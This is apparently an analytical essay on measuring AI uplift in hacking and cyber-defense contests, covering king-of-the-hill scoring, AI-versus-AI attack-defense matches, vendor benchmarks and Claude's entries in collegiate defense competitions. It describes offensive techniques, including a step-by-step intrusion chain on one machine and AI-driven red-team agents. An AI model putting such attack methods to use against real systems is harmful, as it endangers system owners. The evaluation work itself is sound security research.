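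Bock and colleagues evaluated the contest by counting the flaws that teams reported or exploited, noting which machines changed hands, and relaying what students said they had learned. Every student found the two flaws that the preparatory assignment required, and over half of the class found at least four. The results show that students can play the game and use a wide range of skills in it, but without a comparison group they cannot show that it teaches those skills better than an ordinary exercise. One game among four teams also cannot show how reliably the best team wins.

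The long preparation would matter a great deal in a trial with AI, because students with an AI assistant could write an implant, which is mostly programming, and do most of the search for flaws before the game began. Experimenters who gave out AI access only on the day of the game would miss much of its effect, but if they allowed it from the start, they would have to keep the control teams away from AI for two weeks rather than three hours.

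### Ranked solutions at DEF CON

In 2018, DEF CON added challenges it called king-of-the-hill. Under that year's published rules, each team connects to its own address and tries to produce the best solution to a problem. Teams cannot patch anything or evict each other. In every tick, the team in first place earns 10 points, and the next four places earn 6, 3, 2 and 1. Teams that tie for a place all receive its points.

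SRLabs illustrates the format with a possible task in which teams write the shortest shellcode (machine code that an attacker injects into a program) that reads a flag, and each new round bans more byte values. Suppose that the six best entries are 30, 34, 38, 45, 60 and 90 bytes long. If AI helps the last team cut its entry from 90 bytes to 61, the team still earns nothing. But if the second team uses AI to get from 34 bytes to 29, it gains 4 points per tick and the former leader loses 4. An experimenter should therefore record the length of each entry as well as its rank. One team's AI access does not change the length of another team's entry unless the other team can see the AI-assisted solution.

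Success in these challenges seems to depend on somewhat different skills from the rest of the finals. Hume, a programmer with no experience of writing exploits, found that he could contribute because the challenges involved more programming (*DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups*, 2018). The results in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) also suggest this. The team A\*0\*E equaled the best defense score but earned only 37 of the 200 available king-of-the-hill points, while Sauercloud, which trailed it in both attack and defense, earned 166.

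The 2026 finals again combined king-of-the-hill with attack-defense, according to the Korean newspaper 서울신문's report *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026). The organizers appear not to have published an AI policy for those finals, but *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* (이, 2026) reports that they allowed AI without restriction, after a qualifying round that penalized solving challenges with AI alone.

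Some proposals to save hacking contests from AI involve this kind of game. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) describes the security company OtterSec's offer of $100,000 to contests that try new formats. Debono calls attack-defense and king-of-the-hill a step in the right direction, but defines king-of-the-hill as the repeated scoring of teams' submissions, so the recommendation has little bearing on games where teams fight for control of a machine. Debono also doubts that contests for the shortest program will last, because language models are very good at improving a solution in small steps. That seems plausible, although the article offers no data. If most teams used the same models to reach the best possible answer, they would tie for first place and the ranking would not measure any difference in their skill.

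Ranked challenges have an advantage over puzzles because a team can keep improving after it finds a working answer. But they have no defender who closes holes or throws out intruders. Only the contested machines of TryHackMe and NetKotH and the contested network at Maryland are of much use for testing AI against live opponents.

### What a ten-minute head start is worth

In a hypothetical 60-minute game, two teams compete for one machine, and whichever team holds it earns one point per minute. Each team would normally need 20 minutes to break in. AI access cuts Team A's time to 10 minutes and changes nothing else.

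If the first team inside locks the other out, Team A holds the machine from minute 10 to the end and wins 50 to 0. If the teams share control equally once both are in, A earns 10 points before B gets in and each team earns 20 over the remaining 40 minutes, so A wins 30 to 20. The same gain in speed produces a 50-point gap in the first game and a 10-point gap in the second.

The gap can also overstate what AI did for A. Without AI, both teams would have arrived at minute 20, and each could have expected 20 points. If the teams share control, A gains 10 points from AI and B loses none. If the first team to arrive can lock the other out, A gains 30 and B loses 20, so two fifths of the 50-point gap comes from B's loss.

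Intermediate cases follow from one quantity, the share *s* of the 40 contested minutes during which A holds the machine:

A's points = 10 + 40s

B's points = 40 × (1 − s)

With s = 1 the result is 50 to 0, and with s = 1/2 it is 30 to 20. If B is better at holding the machine and keeps it for 25 of the 40 minutes, the teams tie at 25 points each, and the score does not reveal that AI halved A's time to break in.

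Organizers influence *s* through several choices. Some are easy to overlook because they look like housekeeping.

A reset restores the original machine and reopens any holes the holder has patched, which makes a good patch less valuable and a fast attack script more valuable. NetKotH's hosts play the part of system administrators and may reset a machine, patch it, change its passwords or replace it at any time. On TryHackMe, players can vote for a reset, but TryHackMe's *Guide to King of the Hill* says they should do so only when the machine is broken, not because somebody has patched it. Suppose the hosts of the two-team game reset the machine every ten minutes, both teams have a working attack by minute 20, and whoever gets back in first locks the other out until the next reset. If each team is equally likely to win each race, the average result is again 30 to 20. But if A's agent can repeat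 its attack a few seconds faster than B's players can, A wins every race and the result is 50 to 0.

Locking a rival out is harder when the machine has several holes, because the holder has to close all of them and the rival needs only one. If the holder has an 80% chance of closing any given hole in time, it locks the rival out in 80% of games when there is one hole. With four holes that it closes independently, it does so in 41% of games. An AI tool that lists every hole on a machine would help the holder more when there are four holes than when there is one, provided that the rival does not have the same tool.

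Rules that protect services take away the simplest defense, which is to switch everything off. Maryland does this through points, while TryHackMe tells players to stop a service only if they cannot patch it any other way. TryHackMe also bans outright lockouts, so players may not shut the machine down, block all traffic with a firewall or disable the basic commands that others need. They may move a service to a different port (the numbered address at which a program listens). NetKotH lets players change a machine's configuration freely and permits attacks that make it unreachable, although hosts commonly ban those attacks.

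Play also depends on the level of access needed to claim a machine. Where ordinary user rights are enough, as at Maryland, rivals can keep reclaiming a machine that nobody fully controls. Requiring root access makes the first claim slower, but the player who makes it can already evict everyone else.

### Measuring entry, holding and recovery separately

The time a team holds a machine depends on how fast it gets in, how well it hardens the machine and how fast it returns after an eviction. Different kinds of AI help can therefore produce the same score. Suppose each team in the two-team game normally breaks in after 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes to retake the machine after each eviction. Each can expect 20 points. The table shows the average result if AI improves one of A's abilities at a time.

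| What AI improves for A | A's first entry | A's average hold once both are in | A's time to retake | Score, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 min | 5 min | 5 min | 20 to 20 |
| Entry | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 30 to 20 |
| Hardening | 20 min | 15 min | 5 min | 30 to 10 |
| Recovery | 20 min | 5 min | 1 min 40 s | 30 to 10 |

A scores 30 points in each of the last three rows, so the score doesn't show whether A got in faster or hardened the machine better. Faster entry would concern people worried about novice intruders, while better hardening would be good news for administrators. A trial should report time to first control, the length of each hold and time to retake separately. An older contest, DC949's *aCTFII*, partly did this by giving points for breaking into a machine and further points for keeping control without stopping its services or restarting it.

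To collect these figures, the organizers need a record of every change of control, since a check once a minute misses short holds. They also need to keep this record off the contested machine, where anyone with root access can alter files. Maryland's method would work well. A team claimed a machine by sending a request from it to a separate scoring server, which the rules put off limits.

Time to first control fairly measures a team's ability to break in only if nobody has changed the machine yet. In the lockout game, B would have got in after 20 minutes, but A patched the machine at minute 10 and B never got in. From the record, B would appear to have been unable to break in. The organizers could avoid this by first timing each team on a private copy, as Maryland's isolated copies would have allowed, and then opening the shared machine. Analysts should count a team that fails within the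 hour as needing more than 60 minutes. Dropping that team would limit the comparison to teams that succeeded, a problem that weakens RAND's figures on speed.

Measuring how long teams hold the machine raises a similar problem. A team that takes the machine at minute 20 of a 60-minute game and never loses it has no completed hold, so an average of completed holds would leave out the best defense in the game. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can handle this by treating the hold as lasting at least 40 minutes. Analysts should treat a hold that ends in a reset the same way, because no rival ended it.

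Even a correct average depends on who is attacking, because the same patch might last five minutes against an expert and the rest of the game against a novice. The organizers could measure hardening more directly by trying each of the machine's original holes at set times and recording which ones still work. They should also record availability (the share of checks that each service passes), because a team can close every hole by breaking the website.

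Time to retake can be measured only for teams that have lost the machine, and teams that harden badly lose it more often. If AI improved hardening, the teams with AI would have few retakes, mostly after losses to unusually strong rivals. Their average could then look worse even if AI had made them faster at retaking the machine. The organizers can get a comparable figure from every team by evicting each one once, without warning, from a private copy of the machine that the team already controls. NetKotH's hosts already change passwords and patch holes during play, so players of that game would not find this strange.

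## AI agents playing both sides of attack-defense matches

The seven machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran programs written only for that contest. Nine years later, Balassone and colleagues put a general-purpose language model on both sides of an attack-defense game. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each in Cyber Mayhem, a two-team game on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team received its own copy of the same vulnerable Linux machine.

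Each team consisted of two agents, an attacker (the red team) and a defender (the blue team). All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, through CAI, the software that Alias Robotics entered in that year's puzzle contests. The defender received the administrator password for its own machine and could look for flaws from the inside, while the attacker received only the rival machine's address. Alias Robotics employs the first two authors and sells a paid version of CAI, and the authors end by urging defenders to adopt it.

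Hack The Box awarded 100 points for a "user flag", which an attacker could reach from an ordinary account, and 200 for a "root flag", which required full control of the machine. A team could therefore earn up to 300 points for attack, plus up to 200 for availability. Twice during the match, the platform awarded up to 100 availability points based on the share of checks that the team's services had passed so far, so early failures lost a team more points than late ones. If the awards came halfway through and at the end, a defender who broke a service for the first half of the match would earn 0 + 50 points, and one who broke it for the second half would earn 100 + 50. A patch has the best chance of keeping the attacker out if it is applied early, when breaking a service also loses the most points.

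### Few flags and many draws

The 23 matches give 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival machine ("initial access") | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured the user flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker captured the root flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
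| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The only root flag came from a machine called Jayne. Team 1's attacker logged in anonymously to a file server and found a user's command history, which contained a database password. The same password worked for remote login, which gave the agent an ordinary account and the user flag. The agent then noticed that the machine's Python ran with root rights no matter who started it, and used it to read the root flag.

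Twelve matches ended in a draw. In nine of them, neither team captured a flag or failed a check, and the score was 200 to 200. Balassone and colleagues credit flags with 3 of the 11 decisive wins, but their match table supports only one, the match on Jayne. In the other two, both teams captured a user flag and the team with better availability won. Availability also decided the remaining eight wins.

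Defenders often lost availability points through their own repairs. They changed things unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings, and the availability checks then failed. According to the match table, 14 of the 21 unpatched machines kept full availability, compared with 11 of the 25 patched ones. Unpatched machines averaged 167 availability points and patched ones 153, though some machines may have been more fragile than others, so the patches may not explain the whole gap. Attackers captured so few flags that a team might have scored about as well with its defender switched off.

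Some good work also went unscored. In the match on a machine called Opera, Team 1's attacker got into Team 2's machine through a flaw in how a website filled in its page templates. Team 1's defender patched the same flaw and two others, including one in a debugging service that anyone on the network could reach. Team 2 never got in, but the match was a draw because Team 1's attacker did not find a flag in time. Six other attackers also got in but took no flag. Balassone and colleagues calculate that if all seven had taken the user flag, 15 matches would have had a winner instead of 11.

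Operators redirected agents that had lost focus. When an attacking agent could not get netcat, a standard networking tool, to open a connection back from the rival machine, the operators suggested using Python instead. The agents did not always follow this advice. The results therefore describe supervised agents, and the operators could have unintentionally helped one team more than the other. The model's provider also limited how fast the agents could send requests, which matters in a 15-minute match.

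Model usage cost $194.21 for the 43 of 46 teams with cost figures, or about $4.50 per team per match. The matches stopped after 23 because Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025.

### Is attack harder than defense?

Balassone and colleagues tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. In their study, 54.3% of teams patched a flaw and 28.3% got into the rival machine, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0193). If attack and defense were equally likely to succeed, and the test's assumptions held, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of such studies. The difference was no longer significant when a successful defense also required full availability, or full availability and no intruder. They conclude that the answer depends on how a successful defense is defined.

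Whether attack or defense looks stronger depends on the definition of a successful defense even more than they suggest. If it means keeping intruders out, then a 28.3% attack success rate means that 71.7% of defenders succeeded, or 33 out of 46, and defense looks far stronger than attack. But 16 of those 33 machines stayed free of intruders without any patch, so their defenders may have contributed nothing. Each definition measures something real, but none puts attack and defense on the same scale. Patching a flaw with the administrator's password is a different task from finding and exploiting one from outside, and there is no reason to expect equally good players to succeed at both equally often.

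A patch can prevent an intrusion, so one team's defense affects the other team's attack. But attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Patches may still have helped, because some attackers probably arrived before the patch or used a different flaw, and both the attacker and the defender were likely to find an easy flaw. Patched machines lost flags less often, in 2 of 25 cases compared with 4 of 21, though these numbers are too small to mean much.

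Hack The Box does not publish a list of each machine's flaws, so when an attacker failed, Balassone and colleagues often could not tell from the records whether it had missed the flaw, botched the attack, run into a patch or done nothing useful. Running the same attacker against an undefended copy of the machine would show how many of the failures the defender had caused.

Progress is also hard to see when the same model plays both sides. Suppose the attacker needs ten minutes to break in and the defender needs eight to patch the flaw. If a new model halves both times, the attacker needs five minutes and the defender four. The defender still patches the flaw first, so the rate of initial access stays at zero even though the model now breaks into machines twice as fast.

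### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats all the results as independent. They call this choice conservative, meaning it makes a false positive less likely. That would be true if the only link were between a team's attack and its defense, and if the two tended to succeed together, because the difference between attack and defense would then vary less than the test assumes.

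But the two teams in a match also shared a machine, which has the opposite effect. If the flaw was easy to spot, both defenders tended to patch it. Both teams patched in nine matches, neither did in seven, and only one did in the other seven. The defenders therefore had the same result in 16 of the 23 matches, compared with about 12 expected for independent defenders with the same success rate. If two teams on the same machine always did the same thing, 46 results would contain no more information than 23. Fisher's test doesn't account for this correlation, so it can overstate the evidence.

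One can check the result by counting matches instead of teams. Subtracting the number of intrusions from the number of patched machines in each match gives differences that add up to 12. If the two kinds of success were equally common, each difference would be about as likely to be negative as positive. Flipping the signs at random gives a total at least as far from zero as 12 about 4.9% of the time. Four of the machines appeared in two matches, and treating both matches on the same machine as one unit raises the figure to about 13%. The advantage of patching over intrusion is therefore much less certain than p = 0.0193 suggests.

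The comparisons that found no significant difference are weak evidence too. In the strictest one, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 points behind to 29.7 points ahead. That interval is compatible with both equal ability and a large advantage for attackers. Yet Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, cite the 23 matches as having "empirically refute[d]" the claim that AI favors attackers. Failing to find a significant advantage for attackers in a small sample does not show that none exists.

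Another reason for caution is that Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decisive matches, even though both teams ran the same model with the same setup. Two equal teams would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so this may be luck. A small habit in how the operators ran the matches may also have favored Team 2, since they neither randomized nor alternated the order of the agents. A trial should have the agents swap sides.

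These matches don't measure uplift, because every team consisted entirely of AI agents. They do show that a live game between agents is cheap to run and that its scores can depend almost entirely on how much each team breaks its own services.

### Matches between different models

With Hack The Box's game no longer available, Alias Robotics built its own. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes ten machines on which two teams play 20-minute matches. Each team again has one attacking and one defending agent, and flags are worth the same as before. A team earns 13 points for each one-minute round in which its service works, up to 260 per match, and loses points for downtime and missing flags. The company matched its own model, alias1, against OpenAI's GPT-5 and against Claude Sonnet 4, once on each machine.

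| Opponent of alias1 | Wins for alias1 | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Ties were the most common result, but they made up 9 of the 20 matches, just short of the majority that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues claim. The researchers also report that services failed frequently and that attackers achieved very little, so a tie may mean that the two teams were equally good or that neither could do anything.

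One match per machine is weak evidence of which model is better. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent attempted the same attack 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85% depending on the model. If the best and worst of these models each tried the attack once, the better one would come out ahead 64% of the time (0.85 × 0.75), the two would have the same result about a third of the time, and the worse one would come out ahead 4% of the time. Since one attempt each often fails to reveal even a gap of 60 percentage points, a record of two wins and four losses against GPT-5 cannot rank the two models.

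Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also tested complete agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against CAI with alias1, but only on the two easiest machines, Cowsay and Pingpong. Their main result was that CAI scored 2.6 times as much as the next best agent. This figure uses CAI's best scores from matchups with four opponents, while each opponent has only the score from its single matchup with CAI. Even if all the agents were equally good, the best of four scores would average about one standard deviation above a single score. On the fairer measure of the average share of available points, CAI got 69.6% and Claude Code and Codex each got 42.6%, a ratio of 1.6. That is still a clear lead, but it comes from very few matches on two easy machines that CAI's own developer built.

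The company's marketing claims more than its research supports. Alias Robotics' *Attack & Defense CTF Benchmarks*, a page for potential customers, says that alias1 "dominates" these contests, although the model lost more matches to GPT-5 than it won. The page also promotes alias1 alongside the 54.3% patching rate from the Hack The Box matches, though every agent in those matches ran Claude Sonnet 4. Only paying subscribers can request access to the ten machines, so independent researchers cannot easily repeat the matches.

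### Does game theory help an agent win?

A later set of matches more closely resembles an uplift study, because one team received strategic advice that the other did not. In *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave agents this advice while they played. Most of these researchers also work for Alias Robotics, and all the agents in these matches ran alias1.

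The advice comes from a separate program that repeats three steps during the match:

1. A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph, a map of what the agent has found and which step could lead to which.
2. An algorithm treats the graph as a game. The attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses where to look for intruders. The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own.
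3. A language model turns the result into a short briefing, and the program adds it to the agent's standing instructions.

In one example from the paper, an attacker can reach its goal through a database or an uploaded file. In equilibrium, it takes the database route about two-thirds of the time. The defender spends a third of its effort on the database and two-thirds on a late step of the file route, so that both routes offer the attacker the same chance of success. The graph contains only what the agent has already found, so the advice can help it choose between known options but cannot reveal a flaw it has missed.

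The researchers tested four ways of giving out this advice on Cowsay and Pingpong, each against a team with no advice. They report 25 matches per pairing. With 25 matches, every percentage would be a multiple of four, but the paper gives figures such as 52.4% and 28.6%, which fit 11 and 6 matches out of 21. The table shows the win, tie and loss counts that best fit the published percentages, which total 17 to 22 matches per pairing.

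| Who received advice | Cowsay | Pingpong | Total wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 7–5–9 | 4–12–5 | 11–14 |
| Defender only | 12–3–6 | 5–12–3 | 17–9 |
| Both, separately | 9–4–4 | 3–12–7 | 12–11 |
| Both, with shared information | 8–6–7 | 11–4–6 | 19–13 |

According to the paper's abstract, the last of these teams beat the team without advice "roughly 2:1", and *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* repeats the ratio. It comes from Pingpong alone, where the team won 11 and lost 6, or 1.8 to 1. On Cowsay it won 8 and lost 7. Its record over both machines was 19 to 13, and two equally good teams would produce a result at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The team that advised only its defender had a slightly better record, but that could easily be luck too.

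Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that advice did not help attackers because they became fixated on routes that no longer worked. This could happen in any game with a live opponent, since a defender can close a route after the attacker is advised to use it. However, a record of 11 to 14 is close enough to even that the difference may be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger that a team benefits when its attacker and defender share information. A team whose agents shared a graph and everything they had learned won about 20 matches and lost 6 against a team whose agents received separate advice. Chance would produce such a result only about 1% of the time. Both teams had game-theoretic advice, so the advantage probably came from the sharing. The teams' machines are identical, so any flaw the attacker finds in the rival machine is also in its own, and telling the defender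 about it helps a great deal. The researchers do not state whether the agents without advice also shared information. If they did not, the 19–13 record mixes the effect of advice with the effect of sharing information.

They also tested the advice on a single machine with no opponent. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without advice and in 6 of 14 with it. This is encouraging, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The abstract reports an improvement from 20.0% to 42.9%, but that compares briefings written by fixed rules with briefings written by a language model.

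No preprint appears to have repeated such matches with models released in 2026, or to have entered agents in a king-of-the-hill game for control of a machine. Recent work with newer models tends to use targets without active defenders. For example, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 existing puzzle-style challenges. The low rates of intrusion in the Hack The Box matches are therefore weak evidence about current agents. Newer models would probably complete more attacks within 15 minutes, but as defenders they would also patch faster and perhaps break fewer services. It is hard to predict which change would matter more.

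## AI in defense contests with an organizers' red team

The agents in the Hack The Box matches each defended a single machine for 15 minutes against a copy of themselves. Anthropic's model Claude has faced a harder test in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where it had to protect a whole network against experienced human attackers for up to 16 hours. CCDC is an annual American contest for university students, with regional rounds and a national final. The students form blue teams, which only defend, and the organizers recruit a red team, mostly security professionals, to attack them.

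### Running a company under attack

Stanford Applied Cyber, a regular competitor, says on its page *Cyber Defense* that every team of eight starts with the same company network, typically an even mix of Linux and Windows machines. The team has to keep websites, mail servers and other services available while the red team tries to break in. Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) describes a regional contest in which each team had to defend 13 machines that the organizers had deliberately misconfigured.

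Teams also receive business tasks, known as injects. At that regional contest, they had to draw a diagram of their network, write a password policy and compose a poem about good security practices. Volunteers played customers with outlandish requests, such as help with killing a spider. The interruptions are part of the test, since real administrators rarely get to deal with an intruder uninterrupted. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) recounts that one team at the 2026 national final had to rebuild from scratch the systems that control who can log in, while business requests kept arriving.

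Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, teams earn points for working services and completed injects. They lose points for excessive downtime, for using the organizers' recovery services and for successful intrusions. A thorough incident report can reduce the penalty for an intrusion. The national rules give no weights, but a separate defense contest at Iowa State University does, in ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*:

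| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Automated checks of services, every 5 minutes | 20% |
| Flags that the red team steals or plants | 20% |
| Usability, as judged by volunteers playing users | 20% |
| Unexpected requests from users | 15% |
| Red team's opinion of the defense | 10% |
| Documentation | 10% |
| Intrusion reports | 5% |

Human judges grade the last five components, which make up 60% of the score. The flag score also depends partly on writing, because a team loses 100 points for each lost flag but can earn back up to 50 by explaining how the attacker got in and how the team will prevent a repeat. An AI assistant that writes good reports could therefore raise a team's total considerably without keeping any attackers out.

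NCCDC disqualifies any team that attacks a system outside its own network, so a team cannot use AI to steal points from another team or copy a rival's exploit. This rule removes the most direct forms of interference (one team's treatment changing another team's outcome). But the same red team attacks every team, and if AI helps one team lock the attackers out, they may spend the extra time attacking that team's rivals. A shared red team is still a promising basis for a trial, provided that the organizers control how the attackers divide their time.

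### Four results from the middle of the field

Anthropic's all-AI teams have four known results in CCDC.

| Contest | Claude's rank | Rivals it beat | Known differences in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | No physical devices, such as cameras, to defend |
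| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | No camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | Two attackers of its own, both using Claude |

Anthropic itself reported the 2025 results. In the eight-hour qualifier, its researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. The contest's length also caused a problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Whenever Claude neared the limit, it wrote a summary of its progress to a file and continued from there. This mostly worked, but in a qualifying contest Claude eventually began to muse quasi-philosophically and stopped defending the network.

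For the 16-hour regional, Claude had a better tool and ran as several specialized agents, some securing machines while others responded to incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. Claude failed completely on one server because logging in started an animation of an aquarium. The text characters that made up the fish filled Claude's memory, and the summary that followed left out what it had been trying to do. Axios points out that a person can stop the animation with one keystroke. The red team caused neither this failure nor the rumination, but a 15-minute match on one tidy machine probably would not have revealed either problem.

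The main source on the March 2026 regional is the blog post *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* by Qweary (2026), who volunteered on the red team and developed Swarnam, an AI attack system. Qweary describes the all-AI team as probably the first in a live contest of this kind, although Anthropic had entered the same regional a year earlier. Qweary also mentions two AI teams at the 2026 qualifier, but their results do not appear to be public. As of September 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team blog listed no article on its 2026 entries, and the organizers do not seem to have published a report on them either.

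According to Qweary, two Anthropic research fellows ran the team, which had 30 to 40 agents. It did worse than most student teams at keeping services running, and it lost more points to the red team than most did. Qweary believes it answered more injects than all the student teams combined, but the volunteers who marked its answers judged over half of them nonsensical, hallucinatory or incomplete.

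Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026), slides from the organizers' debrief, lists 13 business tasks apart from an exit survey. Ten student teams completed 115 of the 130 possible answers. If the eight student teams in the Western regional answered at the same rate, Claude would have had to answer each task about seven times to match their combined total, so it probably sent in many duplicates or revisions. The Northeast students' marks were also low, averaging about 38% across the 13 tasks. Poor answers under time pressure are therefore normal in this contest, and Claude's cannot be called unusually bad without the students' marks from the Western regional.

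The two regional entries had similar ranks but apparently opposite strengths. In 2025 Claude finished sixth even though, according to Anthropic, its services held up better than those of the human teams. In 2026 it finished fifth, and according to Qweary its services did worse than most. Both sources have some interest in how the results are seen. If both are right, the rank doesn't show how well the AI defended its services, which is what an evaluator of AI defense would most want to know.

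At the national final, Claude used up to 32 agents against teams of eight students, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Claude's seventh place may be unofficial, because NCCDC leaves exhibition teams out of its rankings and Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), the winners' account, counts only the ten student teams.

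### Why a rank is not an effect size

An effect size would measure how much difference AI made, for example in points or hours of uptime. It can't be calculated from ranks alone, because the gap between fifth and sixth place might be ten points one year and a thousand the next. No full table of scores for these contests appears to be public.

Ranks also depend on luck and on who else entered. If all nine teams at the regional, including Claude, had been equally good, Claude would have been equally likely to finish in any place. Moving up from sixth to fifth is therefore no evidence of progress, even though the model had changed. In early 2025 Anthropic's most advanced model was Sonnet 3.7, while the 2026 agents signed a message as an Opus model. Seventh place in the national final could be the better performance. Stanford won the Western regional in March 2026 but finished outside the top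 three nationally a month later.

The student teams could also use AI. NCCDC allows only free internet resources, which would seem to exclude a paid AI assistant unless the organizers supply it, but regional contests can vary the rules. At the 2026 Western regional, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude credit, according to Qweary. The contest therefore compared Claude working alone (A in the notation of the first section) with students who could use Claude (HA), and it had no group of unaided students (H). This comparison is loose because the AI team reportedly had no spending limit and nobody has published how much of their credit the students used.

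The missing equipment makes the comparison harder still. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude had an advantage in 2025 because it did not have to defend cameras and similar devices. In 2026 the red team kept setting off sirens and lights on the students' control panels, which simulated a hydroelectric plant, and teams that unplugged the panels lost points. Claude had no panel to defend. How much the missing devices helped Claude depends on whether the organizers left them out of its score or gave it zero for them.

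Attack pressure probably matters more. According to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), again one participant's account, the national final assigned two to four attackers to each blue team. Qweary's group of four collected over 2,500 points in accepted attack reports against a team that had earned fewer than 1,000 points from its services. Qweary considered that team exceptional, yet it finished sixth of the ten student teams. It may have been weaker than it looked to its attackers, or it may have drawn unusually strong ones. With penalties this large, the choice of attackers could easily move a team several places.

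Two veterans on the red team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, directed Anthropic's Claude Code to attack Claude, while other members attacked the students. Claude's seventh place therefore reflects how well the two used Claude Code to attack as well as how well Claude defended. Claude might have ranked differently against another pair, or against the same pair without AI.

At the Western regional every attacker could attack every team, which avoids unequal assignments, but the pressure on teams could still differ. Qweary mentions that the red team's leader sometimes asked for more or less pressure on particular teams. This is sensible in a contest meant to teach students, since a team overwhelmed by attacks learns little, but in a trial it could completely hide the effect of AI. Suppose the red team makes 20 attempts to break into each network, and half succeed. AI then helps one team stop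 three quarters of the attempts, so only five succeed. If the leader responds by doubling the number of attempts on that team, 10 of the 40 succeed, and the team's penalties are the same as they would have been without AI.

### Attackers with AI in 2026

Many attackers used AI during the 2026 season. The Northeast organizers' slides jokingly name Claude "Red Team MVP" and list over $3,000 in spending on it, or more than $300 for each of the red team's ten human members. The slides do not show who used it or for what.

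At the Western regional, Qweary's system, Swarnam, ran on Claude Code. Swarnam is a group of specialized AI agents that takes a target and a goal from an operator, carries out the steps and records them. The operator can let it work alone or supervise it closely. Eight cybersecurity students volunteered for the red team. Four used Swarnam and four did not, which Qweary describes as an organic comparison group.

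This is the closest any of these contests comes to having a treated group and a control group, but nobody appears to have published what the eight achieved. Qweary, who built the system, calls the difference between operators with and without it "immense", but this is an impression, and it covers the whole red team, including professionals.

Even published scores would not show whether Swarnam helped. The blog does not describe random assignment, so the students who used Swarnam may have been keener or more experienced. They also received personal help from its developer. On the other hand, several did not get the full benefit of the system. Connecting it to the Anthropic-sponsored accounts took much of the first day, and some students gave up and went back to simpler methods or used their own accounts.

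The two groups also worked on the same side. Qweary passed access gained with Swarnam to teammates and finished attacks they had started. A student without the system could therefore score with its help, which would make the measured difference too small. A student with the system might also break into a machine first and leave less for the others to find, which would make the difference too large. In either case, the score of an attacker without AI would not measure what that person could have done in a contest where nobody had it.

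Even a randomized comparison of four students against four could detect only a very consistent difference. There are 70 ways to choose four students out of eight. If every student with Swarnam outscored every student without it, the probability of a separation that complete, in either direction, would be 2 in 70, or about 3%, even if Swarnam had no effect. If just one student without Swarnam outscored just one student with it, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would rise to nearly 6%.

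Qweary also reports submitting over 30 findings to the scorers on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 in an entire event before Swarnam. The increase is at least threefold, and the comparison of one day with whole events may understate it. But it is a comparison of one person with the same person at different contests, and a good deal else had changed:

- The organizers had nearly doubled the number of scored services since the season's earlier invitational events, which gave attackers more to find.
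- One of those events had 45 blue teams and only 8 to 12 attackers, while the regional had nine blue teams and about 30 attackers over its two days.
- Qweary was in a first season of red teaming and had presumably learned from each event.
- At the regional, Qweary worked beside some of the most experienced attackers in the field.

Some of these changes would have raised the count and others may have lowered it. If findings rose in proportion to the number of services, the earlier 5 to 10 would have become 10 to 20, and the remaining gain would be between one and a half times and threefold. This is only a rough illustration, because fewer targets and more competition among attackers would lower the count. The count also includes trivial and serious findings equally, and an agent that records every success may submit small ones that a busy person would not write up. After the first day, the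 organizers asked the red team to submit only findings that were new, creative or particularly damaging, so there is no comparable figure for the second day.

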